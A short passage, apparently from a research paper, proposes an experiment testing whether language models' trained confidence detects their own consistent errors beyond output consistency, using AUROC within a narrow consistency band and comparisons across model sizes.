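The decisive test would measure trained confidence only on answers with nearly the same output consistency, say between 0.80 and 0.85. If confidence merely followed output consistency, it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within this group, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. An AUROC well above 0.5 on unfamiliar subjects would mean that trained confidence depends on something other than output consistency. If that AUROC also rose with model size, larger models would be better at detecting the errors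 they make consistently.

The same experiment could test where the improvement came from. If a large model, after training, assigned low confidence to a small model's consistent errors but not to its own, the improvement would come from greater knowledge rather than a better ability to detect the limits of that knowledge.
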